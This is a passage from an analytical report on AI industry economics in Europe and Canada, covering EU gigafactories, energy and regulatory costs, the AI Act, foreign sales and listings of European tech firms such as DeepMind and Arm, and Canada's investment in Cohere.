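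| EU "gigafactories" | seven sites, about €30 billion | planned |

The gigafactories are large AI data centres that public and private money would jointly fund. In April 2025 the European Commission wanted up to five, with about 100,000 advanced chips each, for €20 billion. By 13 November 2026 the plan had grown to seven for about €30 billion, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026).

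That is about €4.3 billion a site, roughly enough for 100,000 chips and the buildings to house them. Seven such sites would hold 700,000 chips, about an eighth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The total budget equals about two months of Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026. But if Mistral could rent a whole gigafactory, it would have 26 times as many chips as the cluster that trained Large 4.

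At the end of November, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). Tripling Europe's share would be much harder than tripling its capacity, because other regions are building too. If the world's capacity grew tenfold by 2030, Europe's would have to grow thirtyfold. Europe could also meet the target without gaining much control over its computing capacity, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of its cloud market and their European data centres would count towards the 15%.

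Expensive electricity raises the cost of each of these projects. In 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, found in a report for the Commission that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. A 100-megawatt data centre running all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so paying five euro cents more per kilowatt-hour than an American competitor would add €44 million to its annual costs. It would hold about 38,000 chips, which cost about €265 million a year if the owner spreads their price over five years. The extra cost of electricity would therefore be about a sixth of the annual cost of the chips. The disadvantage is smaller in Scandinavia and France, which have plentiful hydroelectric or nuclear power, and this helps explain why Mistral builds there.

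Grid delays do more damage. In 2025 the energy research group Ember found that new data centres in Europe's main hubs, such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Dublin, waited seven to ten years on average for a connection. A developer that waits even three years misses several generations of models. Building further north doesn't always solve the problem. The International Energy Agency found in November 2026 that planned projects in Denmark and Finland far exceeded what the grids there could support and that companies would not build all of them, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

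### Do the EU's rules hold its developers back?

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to delay parts of its AI Act by two years. The Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for companies that make or use AI. The executives argued that unclear and overlapping rules would slow European companies down while American and Chinese ones advanced. Compliance also takes up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large developer's.

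The General Data Protection Regulation has limited the use of personal data since 2018. Draghi's report cited an estimate that the regulation had raised data costs for European companies by about 20% compared with American ones. European copyright law also lets publishers refuse the use of their work in AI training.

The AI Act requires Mistral, like every developer of a general-purpose model, to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their training took more than 10^25 calculations, the point above which the Act presumes that a model could cause large-scale harm. Each of the chips that trained Large 4 can do about 2.5 × 10^15 calculations a second at a precision common in training, so 3,800 of them running at 40% of that speed would pass the threshold in about a month. Large 4 has therefore probably crossed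 it, in which case Mistral would have to test the model for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The same duties apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek when they sell in the EU, so the Act gives them no advantage over Mistral there. Mistral could follow lighter rules only by not selling in its home market. The duties for general models began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later, long after American companies had taken the lead. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mistral's maximum fine would be tens of millions of euros, compared with the €3 billion it has just raised.

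Britain offers a rough test of whether the AI Act has held back European developers. It left the EU before the Act passed and has no equivalent law, yet it has no independent developer of general models as valuable as Mistral. Britain kept a close copy of the EU's data rules, so the comparison is little help in judging their effect. Those rules may have done more harm than the AI Act, although they also help Mistral, because a bank that is nervous about sending personal data abroad is a natural buyer of a model it can run itself.

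The EU has given the executives part of what they wanted. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. The dates for general models did not change. The amendment helps Mistral's customers more than Mistral, because the postponed duties fall mainly on companies that build or use high-risk systems. A bank can now put a Mistral model into its lending software more than a year before the strictest rules apply, which may bring some sales forward.

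## European companies sold or listed abroad, from DeepMind to Arm

American investors led Mistral's early funding rounds, but it is still an independent French company. Many other European technology companies have sold themselves to foreign buyers or listed their shares in New York. A sale moves ownership abroad, while a foreign listing may move only the share trading.

### Many start-ups, few giants

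Yoram Wijngaarde, founder of Dealroom, an Amsterdam company that collects data on start-ups, presented its figures on European technology at an event in Turin in October 2026. The counts below come from *Dealroom CEO says Europe’s first trillion-dollar startup may already exist* (Dina, 2026).

| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups that have raised at least $100,000 | 54,771 | 79,432 |
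| Start-ups that have raised at least $100 million | 1,233 | 5,115 |
| Larger group as a share of all | 2.3% | 6.4% |

The United States has about one and a half times as many start-ups as Europe, but four times as many that have raised $100 million. If European start-ups raised that much at the American rate of 6.4%, Europe would have about 3,500 such companies, which would close about three-fifths of the gap. The rest of the gap exists because Europe has fewer start-ups.

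The percentages cover companies of all ages on a single day, so they are not survival rates. Suppose one start-up in ten raises $100 million in both America and Europe, always in its tenth year. If half of American start-ups but only a quarter of European ones were at least ten years old, the percentages would be 5% for America and 2.5% for Europe, even though the odds were identical. American venture capital is decades older than Europe's, so company age probably explains some of the real difference.

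Some companies drop out of the European figures because they move to California before their largest funding rounds or are sold before they need $100 million. To measure survival, Dealroom would have to follow every start-up founded in one year and record which grew, closed, moved or were sold.

Dealroom counts 56 venture-backed European companies worth more than $10 billion and four worth more than $100 billion: Spotify, Arm, Booking.com and Revolut. None of the four trades on a European exchange. Spotify and Arm are listed in New York, and the London banking app Revolut is private. The American company now called Booking Holdings bought Booking.com, a Dutch travel site, for about $133 million in 2005 and still owns it.

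### Google's purchase of DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Its early investors included Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn. Google bought the company in January 2014 for £400 million, then about $660 million.

DeepMind sold itself to Google mainly because it needed funding. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream. Hassabis disliked the time that fundraising took from research. In a July 2026 lecture, *The Future of AI*, he defended the sale by saying that staying independent would have required $7 billion, which was not available then. Facebook had reportedly offered more than Google, but Hassabis chose Google.

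Under Google, DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain. The combined unit makes the Gemini models. Their success led OpenAI to declare an internal "code red" at the end of 2025.

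For years Hassabis ran all this from London. In August 2026 he was stepping down as chief executive, and Alphabet was handing the unit to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in California, according to ThePrint's *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a Bloomberg column. Alphabet was entitled to do this, but London could lose more than one post because, according to the column, senior jobs tend to gather around the top one.

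### Could DeepMind have grown as large alone?

OpenAI is the best argument that DeepMind could have become a trillion-dollar firm if it had stayed independent. OpenAI started almost two years after Google bought DeepMind, partly because its founders feared Google's lead in AI, and investors have since valued it at $1.25 trillion. It also showed that a laboratory could take billions from Microsoft without becoming a subsidiary. DeepMind had a five-year head start on OpenAI and some of the best researchers in the field.

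DeepMind's founders tried to regain their independence from Google. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book, Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the separation. Lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years, but Google would not let DeepMind leave.

Hoffman's money would not have lasted long. DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion between 2017 and 2019, three times what Google had paid for it, and Alphabet then wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. An independent DeepMind would have needed several investors like Hoffman before it had anything to sell. Microsoft did not invest its first $1 billion in OpenAI until 2019.

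DeepMind might also have bet on the wrong research. According to the *Book review*, it underestimated how much models would improve simply by growing larger, and fell behind for a time around 2019. Google could correct this by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, whose researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google could also pay for the computing power. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*.

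DeepMind's share of Alphabet's value is hard to estimate. ThePrint notes that Alphabet was worth about $400 billion when Google bought DeepMind and has since added roughly $4 trillion. At 1% of the total, DeepMind would be worth about $44 billion, enough to rank among the larger companies in London's FTSE 100. To be worth a trillion dollars, it would have to account for about 23%. Much of that value would be hard to reproduce outside the company because of the role of Google's search engine, cloud business and own chips.

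An independent DeepMind could have become worth a trillion dollars, but this was unlikely. Facebook was reportedly bidding too, so if Google had not bought DeepMind in 2014, another American company most likely would have. A British buyer or government willing to commit billions to a laboratory without products would have changed that, but none came forward.

### Arm's sale and return to the stock market

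Arm, founded in Cambridge in 1990, designs the basic architecture of processors and licenses it to chipmakers, which also pay a royalty on each chip they sell. Almost every smartphone uses its designs. Unlike DeepMind, Arm was a profitable company listed in London when it was sold. In July 2016, weeks after Britain voted to leave the EU and the pound fell, the Japanese group SoftBank offered £24.3 billion ($32 billion), 43% above the market price, and shareholders accepted.

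SoftBank promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and double its British staff within five years. ThePrint warns that such promises are usually temporary or easy to fudge. SoftBank's promise ended in September 2021, and six months later Arm announced that it would cut up to 15% of its workforce, mostly in Britain and the United States.

SoftBank agreed in 2020 to sell Arm to Nvidia for $40 billion, but the deal collapsed in February 2022 after competition regulators in the United States and Europe objected. SoftBank then decided to take Arm public. British ministers lobbied for a London listing, but Arm listed only on Nasdaq. Its IPO in September 2023 valued it at about $54.5 billion and raised $4.9 billion, all of which went to SoftBank.

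Arm's value has since passed $100 billion, and most of that gain belongs to SoftBank, which has borrowed against its Arm shares partly to invest in OpenAI. The former shareholders, including British pension funds, got a good price in 2016 but missed the later gains. A shortage of start-up money can't explain this loss, because long-term investors already owned a world-leading company and chose to sell it for cash.

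### Spotify and Bending Spoons

Spotify, the Swedish music-streaming company, listed in New York in April 2018 at a value of about $26.5 billion. It sold no new shares, and existing shareholders began trading theirs on the exchange. Its founders kept most of the votes. Its main offices are still in Stockholm, so it remains European by the headquarters test. Its value roughly quadrupled after the New York listing.

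Bending Spoons of Milan buys ageing internet products, such as Evernote, Vimeo and AOL, and rebuilds them. In October 2025 it raised $710 million at a pre-money valuation of $11 billion, in a round led by accounts advised by the American fund manager T. Rowe Price, according to Axios' *Bending Spoons raises $1 billion in IPO* (2026). It also arranged $2.8 billion of debt to buy AOL and other companies.

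Bending Spoons' Nasdaq IPO on 1 July 2026 valued it at about $18.4 billion, and the company and existing shareholders together sold $1.68 billion of shares, according to Quartz (2026). The valuation was 14 times its 2025 revenue of $1.31 billion. The Next Web (2026) described the New York listing as part of a wider move by European start-ups towards deeper American markets. The smart-ring maker Oura, the quantum-computer maker IQM and the electric-truck company Einride were also going public in the United States, according to Tech.eu's *Bending Spoons files for US IPO* (2026).

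Bending Spoons would still have to grow 54-fold to be worth a trillion dollars.

### Why companies look abroad

European pension funds invest little in venture capital. France, Germany and Italy pay most pensions out of current workers' contributions, so they have built up much smaller funds than the Netherlands or Denmark. Trustees of the large funds are also cautious, because a few very successful companies produce most of venture capital's profits and a fund that misses them can lose money. American pension funds began investing in venture capital on a large scale after regulators relaxed their rules in 1979.

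*State of AI in Europe* (2026), by Dealroom and the Dutch-listed technology investor Prosus, says that European pension funds hold €13 trillion and that raising their venture allocation to 3% would release €100 billion. The arithmetic is loose, because 3% of €13 trillion is €390 billion. The increase would be only €100 billion if the funds already held more than 2% in venture capital, and then their allocation would be unlikely to be the problem.

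Wijngaarde's smaller claim in Turin, that an allocation of 1% would raise funding for Europe's larger start-ups by half, is more believable. One per cent is about $150 billion, or $15 billion a year over a decade. European venture investment is running at $89 billion a year, and the claim holds if about a third of that goes to larger companies.

Late-stage European companies already raise money abroad, which affects who owns them. Prosus' *The startup paradox* argues that European start-ups depend on overseas capital once they start growing quickly, and that American firms tend to turn them into large businesses. Prosus has an interest in more European investment, but Mistral's funding history fits its description. Foreign money doesn't force a company to leave, but it does bring directors who know American buyers and exchanges, and who may see an American sale or listing as the natural way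 to get their money back.

Company law is another difficulty, because a start-up that expands from the Netherlands into Germany, France and Italy meets new legal requirements in each country (Hoeijmakers, 2026, *EU Inc*). American states have separate company laws too, but most venture-backed companies register in Delaware, so investors can use nearly the same documents each time. Europe has no equivalent. Tax rules on employees' share options also differ by country. In 2016 Spotify's founders threatened to create jobs in New York instead of Stockholm, partly because Sweden taxed options heavily.

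Language and consumer habits divide the market further, and no change in company law would remove those differences.

Europe's stock exchanges are similarly divided. Euronext owns the exchanges in Paris, Amsterdam, Milan and several other cities, but those in Frankfurt, Stockholm, Madrid and London have different owners, and national regulators supervise most listings. Investors and analysts who specialise in technology are concentrated in New York, which tends to raise the price a technology company can expect there. A New York listing can also help a company join the S&P 500, whose tracker funds must then buy its shares. ThePrint notes that companies may move their headquarters for this reason, which would make a foreign listing more harmful to Europe than Spotify's case suggests.

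American technology companies can also buy European competitors early, as Google did with DeepMind. Europe still gains something from these sales, because founders and employees get money they can invest, and some leave to start companies. Hassabis said in his lecture that many people DeepMind had attracted to Britain were now doing so. Mistral co-founder Arthur Mensch also worked at DeepMind.

### What governments have changed since the Draghi report

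In a September 2024 report to the European Commission, Mario Draghi wrote that no EU company worth more than €100 billion had been built from scratch in the previous fifty years, while all six American companies worth more than €1 trillion had been. The fifty-year cut-off narrowly excluded the German software company SAP, founded in 1972, and "from scratch" ruled out ASML, which began as a joint venture. He also reported that 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had reached a value of $1 billion, and that 40 of them had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

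EU households saved €1,390 billion in 2022, compared with €840 billion for American households, but they kept much more of their wealth in bank deposits. Draghi called for more funded pensions, a stronger European markets regulator and a single legal form for innovative companies.

| Problem | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Listing rules | Listing Act, in force since December 2024: simpler prospectuses and a lower minimum of publicly held shares | New prospectus rules since January 2026; no stamp duty on a company's shares for three years after it lists |
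| Pension money | Commission proposals of November 2025 to expand workplace pensions | Voluntary accord of May 2025: 17 providers aim to put 10% of their main funds into private assets by 2030, half of it in Britain |
| Company law and share options | EU Inc, proposed in March 2026 | Tax relief on options extended in April 2026 to companies with up to 500 staff |

The EU has enacted little of what Draghi asked for. The Commission proposed even the Listing Act in 2022, before his report. The new Scaleup Europe Fund, which invested in Mistral, supplies late-stage money, but its €5 billion is less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised in its IPO.

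EU Inc is the clearest test of whether member states will accept a common system. The Commission proposed an optional European company that founders could register online within 48 hours for no more than €100, with common rules on share transfers, employee options and some insolvencies. Hoeijmakers reports that on 23 October national governments, negotiating in the Council, kept the quick registration but moved away from a central European register, removed the insolvency rules and limited the option scheme to smaller companies, with ceilings of 750 employees and €150 million in annual turnover.

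The option limits would exclude companies just as they start competing with American laboratories for staff. Mistral's annualised revenue was already above $400 million in February. The Council had reason to be careful, because insolvency law decides whether workers and tax offices are paid before lenders. But EU Inc's originators said the negotiations had gutted it, according to Tech.eu's *EU Inc* (2026). The European Parliament still has to agree a final text with the Council, and Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) judged adoption in 2026 difficult.

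Britain has moved faster, helped by having one government and one main exchange. In July 2024, after Arm chose to list in New York, the British regulator relaxed its listing rules and let founders keep extra votes. Yet the payments company Wise announced in June 2025 that it would move its main listing from London to New York. Revolut is a better test of the later reforms, because its chief executive complained in 2024 about the 0.5% tax on buying British shares, which the government has since suspended for newly listed companies.

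### The trillion-dollar forecast

Wijngaarde predicted in Turin that Europe's venture-backed companies would be worth more than its industrial base within five years "if we play our cards right". He also expects one of them to be worth a trillion dollars, possibly one still at an early stage. He gave no date, so this second prediction is hard to disprove. His company, Dealroom, sells data to investors and governments and would benefit from a larger venture capital industry.

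The companies he described as driving Europe's funding were Mistral, the German defence company Helsing and Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AI. Isomorphic weakens his case because it grew out of DeepMind and its parent is Alphabet, so if it became enormous, much of the gain would go to an American company.

Dealroom's own report with Prosus concedes that the United States has won in general-purpose generative AI. It identifies opportunities for Europe in world models, which learn to predict how physical surroundings behave, and in products for health, energy, defence and finance. Draghi's findings cast doubt even on these, since Europe had companies in all these industries over the fifty years he examined and still built no giants from scratch.

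Europe has produced no venture-backed company worth a trillion dollars, but that could partly be bad luck. About nine venture-backed companies, from Apple to Anthropic, have passed a trillion dollars on the stock market, and all are American. Europe has about a quarter as many start-ups that have raised $100 million as the United States, so at the American rate it might have produced two. The comparison is crude because Apple and Nvidia went public after raising far less than $100 million.

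Time is a larger obstacle. A company worth $1 billion today that doubled in value every year would need ten years to reach a trillion dollars. Anthropic took half that time from its first funding round, but it could get computing power from American cloud companies and most of its sales from American businesses. A European company would have to look abroad for both computing power and customers, and refuse offers from foreign buyers for most of a decade.

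## Cohere and Canada

Cohere is Canada's only large model developer. Like Mistral, it sells to companies and governments that want to control their own AI systems, and investors value the two companies about equally. On 29 October 2026 the Canadian government agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.1 billion) in Cohere as part of a funding round, in return for promises that include staying in Canada. Cohere's valuation in that round is C$35.7 billion (US$25.5 billion), which would have to grow about 39-fold to reach a trillion US dollars.

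### Models for private servers

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. All three had studied computer science at the University of Toronto, according to the university's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*. Gomez had interned at Google and co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The company focused on businesses and governments more than consumer products, according to AFP's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026). It makes the Command family of language models, more specialised models for search and translation, and a workplace assistant called North.

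Sacra estimates that about 85% of Cohere's revenue comes from private deployments like those Mistral sells. When a bank sends a request to Claude, Anthropic's price covers the computing power as well as the model. A bank that installs a Cohere model pays Cohere for the software and someone else for the chips. Cohere therefore needs less capital to serve each customer, and it raised only about $1.5 billion in its first six years. But it collects a smaller part of what its customers spend on AI.

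The table's earlier figures come from the University of Toronto's *Nvidia, Salesforce double down on Canadian AI startup Cohere*, BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation* and Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025).

| Date | Valuation | Money raised | Lead investors | Annualised revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
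| June 2023 | $2.2 billion | $270 million | Inovia (Canada) | $13 million | 169 |
| July 2024 | $5.5 billion | $500 million | PSP Investments (Canada) | $35 million (March) | 157 |
| August and September 2025 | $7 billion | $600 million | Radical Ventures and Inovia (Canada) | $100 million | 70 |
| October 2026 | $25.5 billion | up to $5 billion | Schwarz Group (Germany) | $265 million to $400 million | 64 to 96 |

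The last revenue figure is an estimate because Cohere has not published the amount. The company says its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, grew by more than 165% in the year to September 2026. That revenue passed $100 million in August 2025 and, according to Sacra, reached $240 million by the end of that year. If it was between $100 million and $150 million in September 2025, it was between $265 million and $400 million a year later.

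Cohere's sales in 2025 were probably below $150 million. Some reports give $240 million, but that can't be right if the company began the year at an annual rate of $62 million and passed $100 million only in August.

Cohere's growth has slowed. Its annual recurring revenue nearly quadrupled in 2025, but even the higher estimate for September 2026 is only two-thirds above the December 2025 figure. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose ninefold between the end of 2025 and October 2026.

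Cohere also says its number of customers rose twentyfold in a year to 300, which would mean it had only 15 in the autumn of 2025. Revenue grew far less, so either the new customers pay very little so far or Cohere has changed what it counts as a customer. Its customers include Royal Bank of Canada, Bell Canada, the Japanese technology company Fujitsu and the German submarine maker TKMS.

### The agreement with Aleph Alpha

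In April 2026 Cohere announced that it would merge with Aleph Alpha, a German developer founded in Heidelberg in 2019. They signed the agreement on 16 September. A person familiar with the deal said that Cohere, as the larger company, was in fact buying Aleph Alpha (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). The combined company will keep the name Cohere, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, with a research centre in Heidelberg. Aleph Alpha's Samuel Weinbach will become chief research officer. The companies expected regulators to approve the deal before the end of the year, and it was still not complete at the end of October.

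Aleph Alpha brings little revenue to the merger. Its sales in 2023 were less than €1 million, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere Merges with Aleph Alpha* (2026, in Chinese), and it has since moved from building the largest models to software that helps organisations use AI. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding, but much of that was research grants and advance orders. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the total venture capital Aleph Alpha has raised at about $126 million.

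Its more valuable contribution is a shareholder, Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland and the cloud business STACKIT. Schwarz promised €500 million (about $573 million) to the combined company and will supply computing power through STACKIT. It is also building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips. Schwarz gives Cohere a European supplier that isn't subject to American law, and access to German companies and ministries that might hesitate to buy from a Canadian start-up. As with Anthropic's suppliers, some of the money Schwarz invests may return to it as payment for computing power.

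### How much of the round has closed

Cohere announced the "initial close" of its latest funding round on 29 October, meaning that a first group of investors had signed. It is seeking up to C$7 billion ($5 billion) in the round. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that the company would not say how much investors had committed, though its chief financial officer told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it". Taken literally, that is more than C$3.5 billion. The only two investors whose amounts are public, the Canadian government and Schwarz, account for up to C$2.4 billion. The other named investors include Nvidia, Bell Ventures and Prosperity7, the venture arm of Saudi Aramco.

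The C$35.7 billion valuation assumes that Cohere raises the full amount. Bloomberg valued the company at $20.5 billion before the new money, and adding $5 billion gives $25.5 billion. The Financial Times reported a value of about $20 billion for the combined company in April, so its valuation before the new money barely changed in six months.

Gomez said at the announcement that Canada now had the largest AI company outside the United States and China (Trinh, 2026, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*). Among model developers, that is true by a small margin if Cohere raises the full round, because investors valued Mistral at $24 billion in September. If Cohere raised only half the money, it would be worth about $23 billion.

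### What the government gets for C$1.6 billion

The federal government will buy shares in stages, with regular reports on whether Cohere is keeping its promises. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists the main ones:

- at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- at least C$1.7 billion for additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
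- keeping its Canadian incorporation and Canadian headquarters
- research partnerships in Canada, with openings for students and recent graduates
- continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The government has not said what share of the company it will own. If it pays the same price as other investors, C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5%. The government is providing up to 23% of the money in the round, whereas China's state AI fund provided about 2% of DeepSeek's first round.

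The computing promise is worth slightly more than the government's investment. At the cost per chip of the EU's planned gigafactories, C$1.7 billion would pay for a data centre with about 25,000 advanced chips. That is more than six times as many chips as Mistral used to train Large 4, but Anthropic's compute contracts will cost C$1.7 billion in about six days.

### Can Canada hold Cohere to its promises?

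Staged payment is the government's best protection, because it can withhold the next instalment if Cohere falls behind, but that protection shrinks with each payment. A 4.5% stake gives it little influence in a shareholder vote unless the stake comes with special rights, and nobody outside the deal knows whether it does. McIntyre (2026) reported in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* that Canada Development Investment Corporation, the state-owned company that negotiated the investment, declined to disclose the terms.

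The published wording also leaves Cohere a lot of freedom. The promise to keep a Canadian headquarters allows a second one in Berlin, and would allow Cohere to list its shares in New York or move much of its research to Heidelberg. The promises on jobs and computing have a deadline of 2030, after which Cohere could presumably cut both, as Arm cut jobs after SoftBank's promise expired.

Canada's government has been better able to block foreign takeovers than to enforce the promises buyers make. Under the Investment Canada Act, it can review and block the sale of a Canadian company to foreign buyers, as it did in 2010 when the mining company BHP bid for the fertiliser producer Potash Corporation. After U.S. Steel bought the Canadian steelmaker Stelco in 2007, it cut production and jobs that it had promised to maintain. The government sued under the same law in 2009 and settled two years later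 in exchange for new promises.

### Objections to the investment

The federal government's C$1.6 billion stake in Cohere is probably its largest ever in a single private technology company. According to Scott (2026), in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, it is about three times the size of the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which the government announced in June to invest in smaller companies. Some policy experts questioned such a large bet on one company, and venture investors wanted to know which milestones Cohere has to meet and what control the government has.

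Adam Chambers, a Conservative member of parliament, asked why the government needed to invest. If the terms were good, he argued, Canada's pension funds and private investors should have supplied the money. The government's own description partly supports him. Prime Minister Mark Carney called the investment commercial, and the government made it alongside private investors, so Cohere could presumably have raised a smaller round without it. But private investors would not have asked for 1,000 Canadian jobs, and the round's lead investor is German. The government is paying mainly for Cohere's commitments, and taxpayers can't judge whether those are worth C$1.6 billion until they see the terms.

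In *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026), Lucy Hargreaves, who runs the policy group Build Canada, objects to the government being Cohere's owner, funder, customer and regulator at once. In June the government said it would act as a "strategic anchor customer" for Canadian AI companies, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder*. An official who chooses Cohere's software now also raises the value of the government's shares, which makes it harder to choose a better product from another company. Hargreaves had argued in June that the government should free private capital to back Canadian companies instead of becoming a venture capitalist itself.

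Ministers reply that size matters in strategic industries and that other countries support their own companies. The American government, for example, has recently taken stakes in chipmakers and quantum-computing companies. Finance minister François-Philippe Champagne called Cohere "a poster child" for this kind of investment, according to Riehl's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* (2026). AI minister Evan Solomon points to companies Canada has lost, such as the Toronto chip designers Taalas and Tenstorrent, and says his job is to give others reasons to stay. Some founders agree with him. James Neufeld, who runs the software company Samdesk, argued in June for concentrating public money on fewer companies.

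Criticism from Jim Balsillie, former co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry, is harder to answer because he favours strategic government investment. He argued that the Cohere deal undermines the case for such investment.

Canada's technology industry is small enough that the same people often appear on several sides of a deal. Patrick Pichette, a former finance chief of Google, was a partner at Inovia and a director of Cohere. In November 2025 he urged the government to declare Cohere a national champion. In September 2026 Carney chose him to lead Digital Transformation Canada, an agency that will use government purchasing to support Canadian technology companies. Inovia then took part in the October round.

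Pichette told members of parliament on 19 November that he had left Cohere's board and that his chief operating officer would make decisions about the company, as McIntyre (2026) reported in *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*. He acknowledged that he had known about the investment talks before he took the job. His Inovia holdings were due to go into a blind trust "in the coming weeks", about two months after his appointment. An independent trustee manages a blind trust without telling the owner what it holds.

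### Canadian research and American companies

Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist, moved from the United States to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked the American military's funding of AI research. He worked on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. Most computer scientists then considered them a dead end. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) kept paying for the work, and from 2004 it funded a small group of researchers led by Hinton that included Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. In Edmonton, Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta developed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

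In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. It made errors on about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the next best entry. The three formed a company with no products and sold it at auction to Google in 2013 for $44 million. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI.

Other people trained in Canada followed similar paths. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, earned his doctorate under Sutton. Ian Goodfellow, who did his doctorate in Montreal, went to Google and OpenAI. The Toronto professor Jimmy Ba co-founded Elon Musk's xAI, and Chris Olah, who is from Toronto, co-founded Anthropic.

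Many other researchers joined foreign companies without leaving Canada. Between 2016 and 2018, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Samsung and DeepMind opened or expanded AI laboratories there, partly to hire graduates of Canadian universities. The researchers spent their salaries in Canada, but the value of their work went to foreign shareholders. The companies could also close these laboratories, as DeepMind did in Edmonton in 2023.

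The federal government introduced the world's first national AI strategy in 2017. It gave CIFAR C$125 million over five years to pay for research posts and support three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The strategy achieved its aims of keeping professors in Canada and training more students. In December 2024 the deputy prime minister, Chrystia Freeland, said that Canada had 10% of the world's top AI researchers, the second-largest share of any country (Government of Canada, *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere*, 2024).

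However, the strategy did not pay for large computing clusters, supply late-stage investment or make the government an early customer. Training a leading model soon cost more than the strategy's whole budget. The people the strategy had trained needed employers that could afford the experiments, and nearly all of those were American.

Canada's lack of a trillion-dollar company is not very surprising, because its economy is about a thirteenth the size of the American one. Nine American companies that began with venture capital have passed a trillion dollars in value, so a proportional share for Canada would be less than one. The lack of Canadian model developers worth $50 billion or $100 billion is stronger evidence that something went wrong after the research stage.

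### Element AI's sale in 2020

Element AI was Canada's first attempt to build a large company from this research. Bengio, the entrepreneur Jean-François Gagné and several others founded it in Montreal in 2016. It raised about $257 million, some of it from Quebec's public pension manager and the provincial government. In November 2020 the American software company ServiceNow agreed to buy it, reportedly for $230 million, less than it had raised. ServiceNow kept many of the researchers and wound down most of the work for Element AI's customers.

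Element AI had money, famous researchers and political support, but few products. It tried to build AI for banks, insurers and ports, and each customer had different data and a different problem, so one project helped little with the next. General language models have since reduced that difficulty, because Cohere can sell the same model to a bank and a submarine maker. But much of Cohere's work is still fitting the model to each customer's systems, and that part of the business grows only as fast as the company can hire engineers. Public money could not have solved Element AI's problem, and Cohere is a better candidate for public money mainly because customers already pay for its products.

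### Electricity, visas and public computing money

Canada's cheap electricity saves an AI company little compared with the cost of its chips. Hydroelectric dams supply more than half of the country's electricity, and large users in Quebec pay some of the lowest prices in North America. Cohere's promised 25,000 chips would need about 66 megawatts. If Canadian power were three American cents cheaper per kilowatt-hour, the company would save about $17 million a year, while the chips cost about $200 million a year.

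Provinces also ration connections to the grid. Since 2023, Quebec ministers have decided which projects of five megawatts or more may connect. Alberta's grid operator limited new large connections to a total of 1,200 megawatts until 2028, although developers had asked for more than 16,000. British Columbia offers AI data centres 300 megawatts every two years. These limits would accommodate Cohere's needs but would rule out anything like the gigawatt sites that American developers are building.

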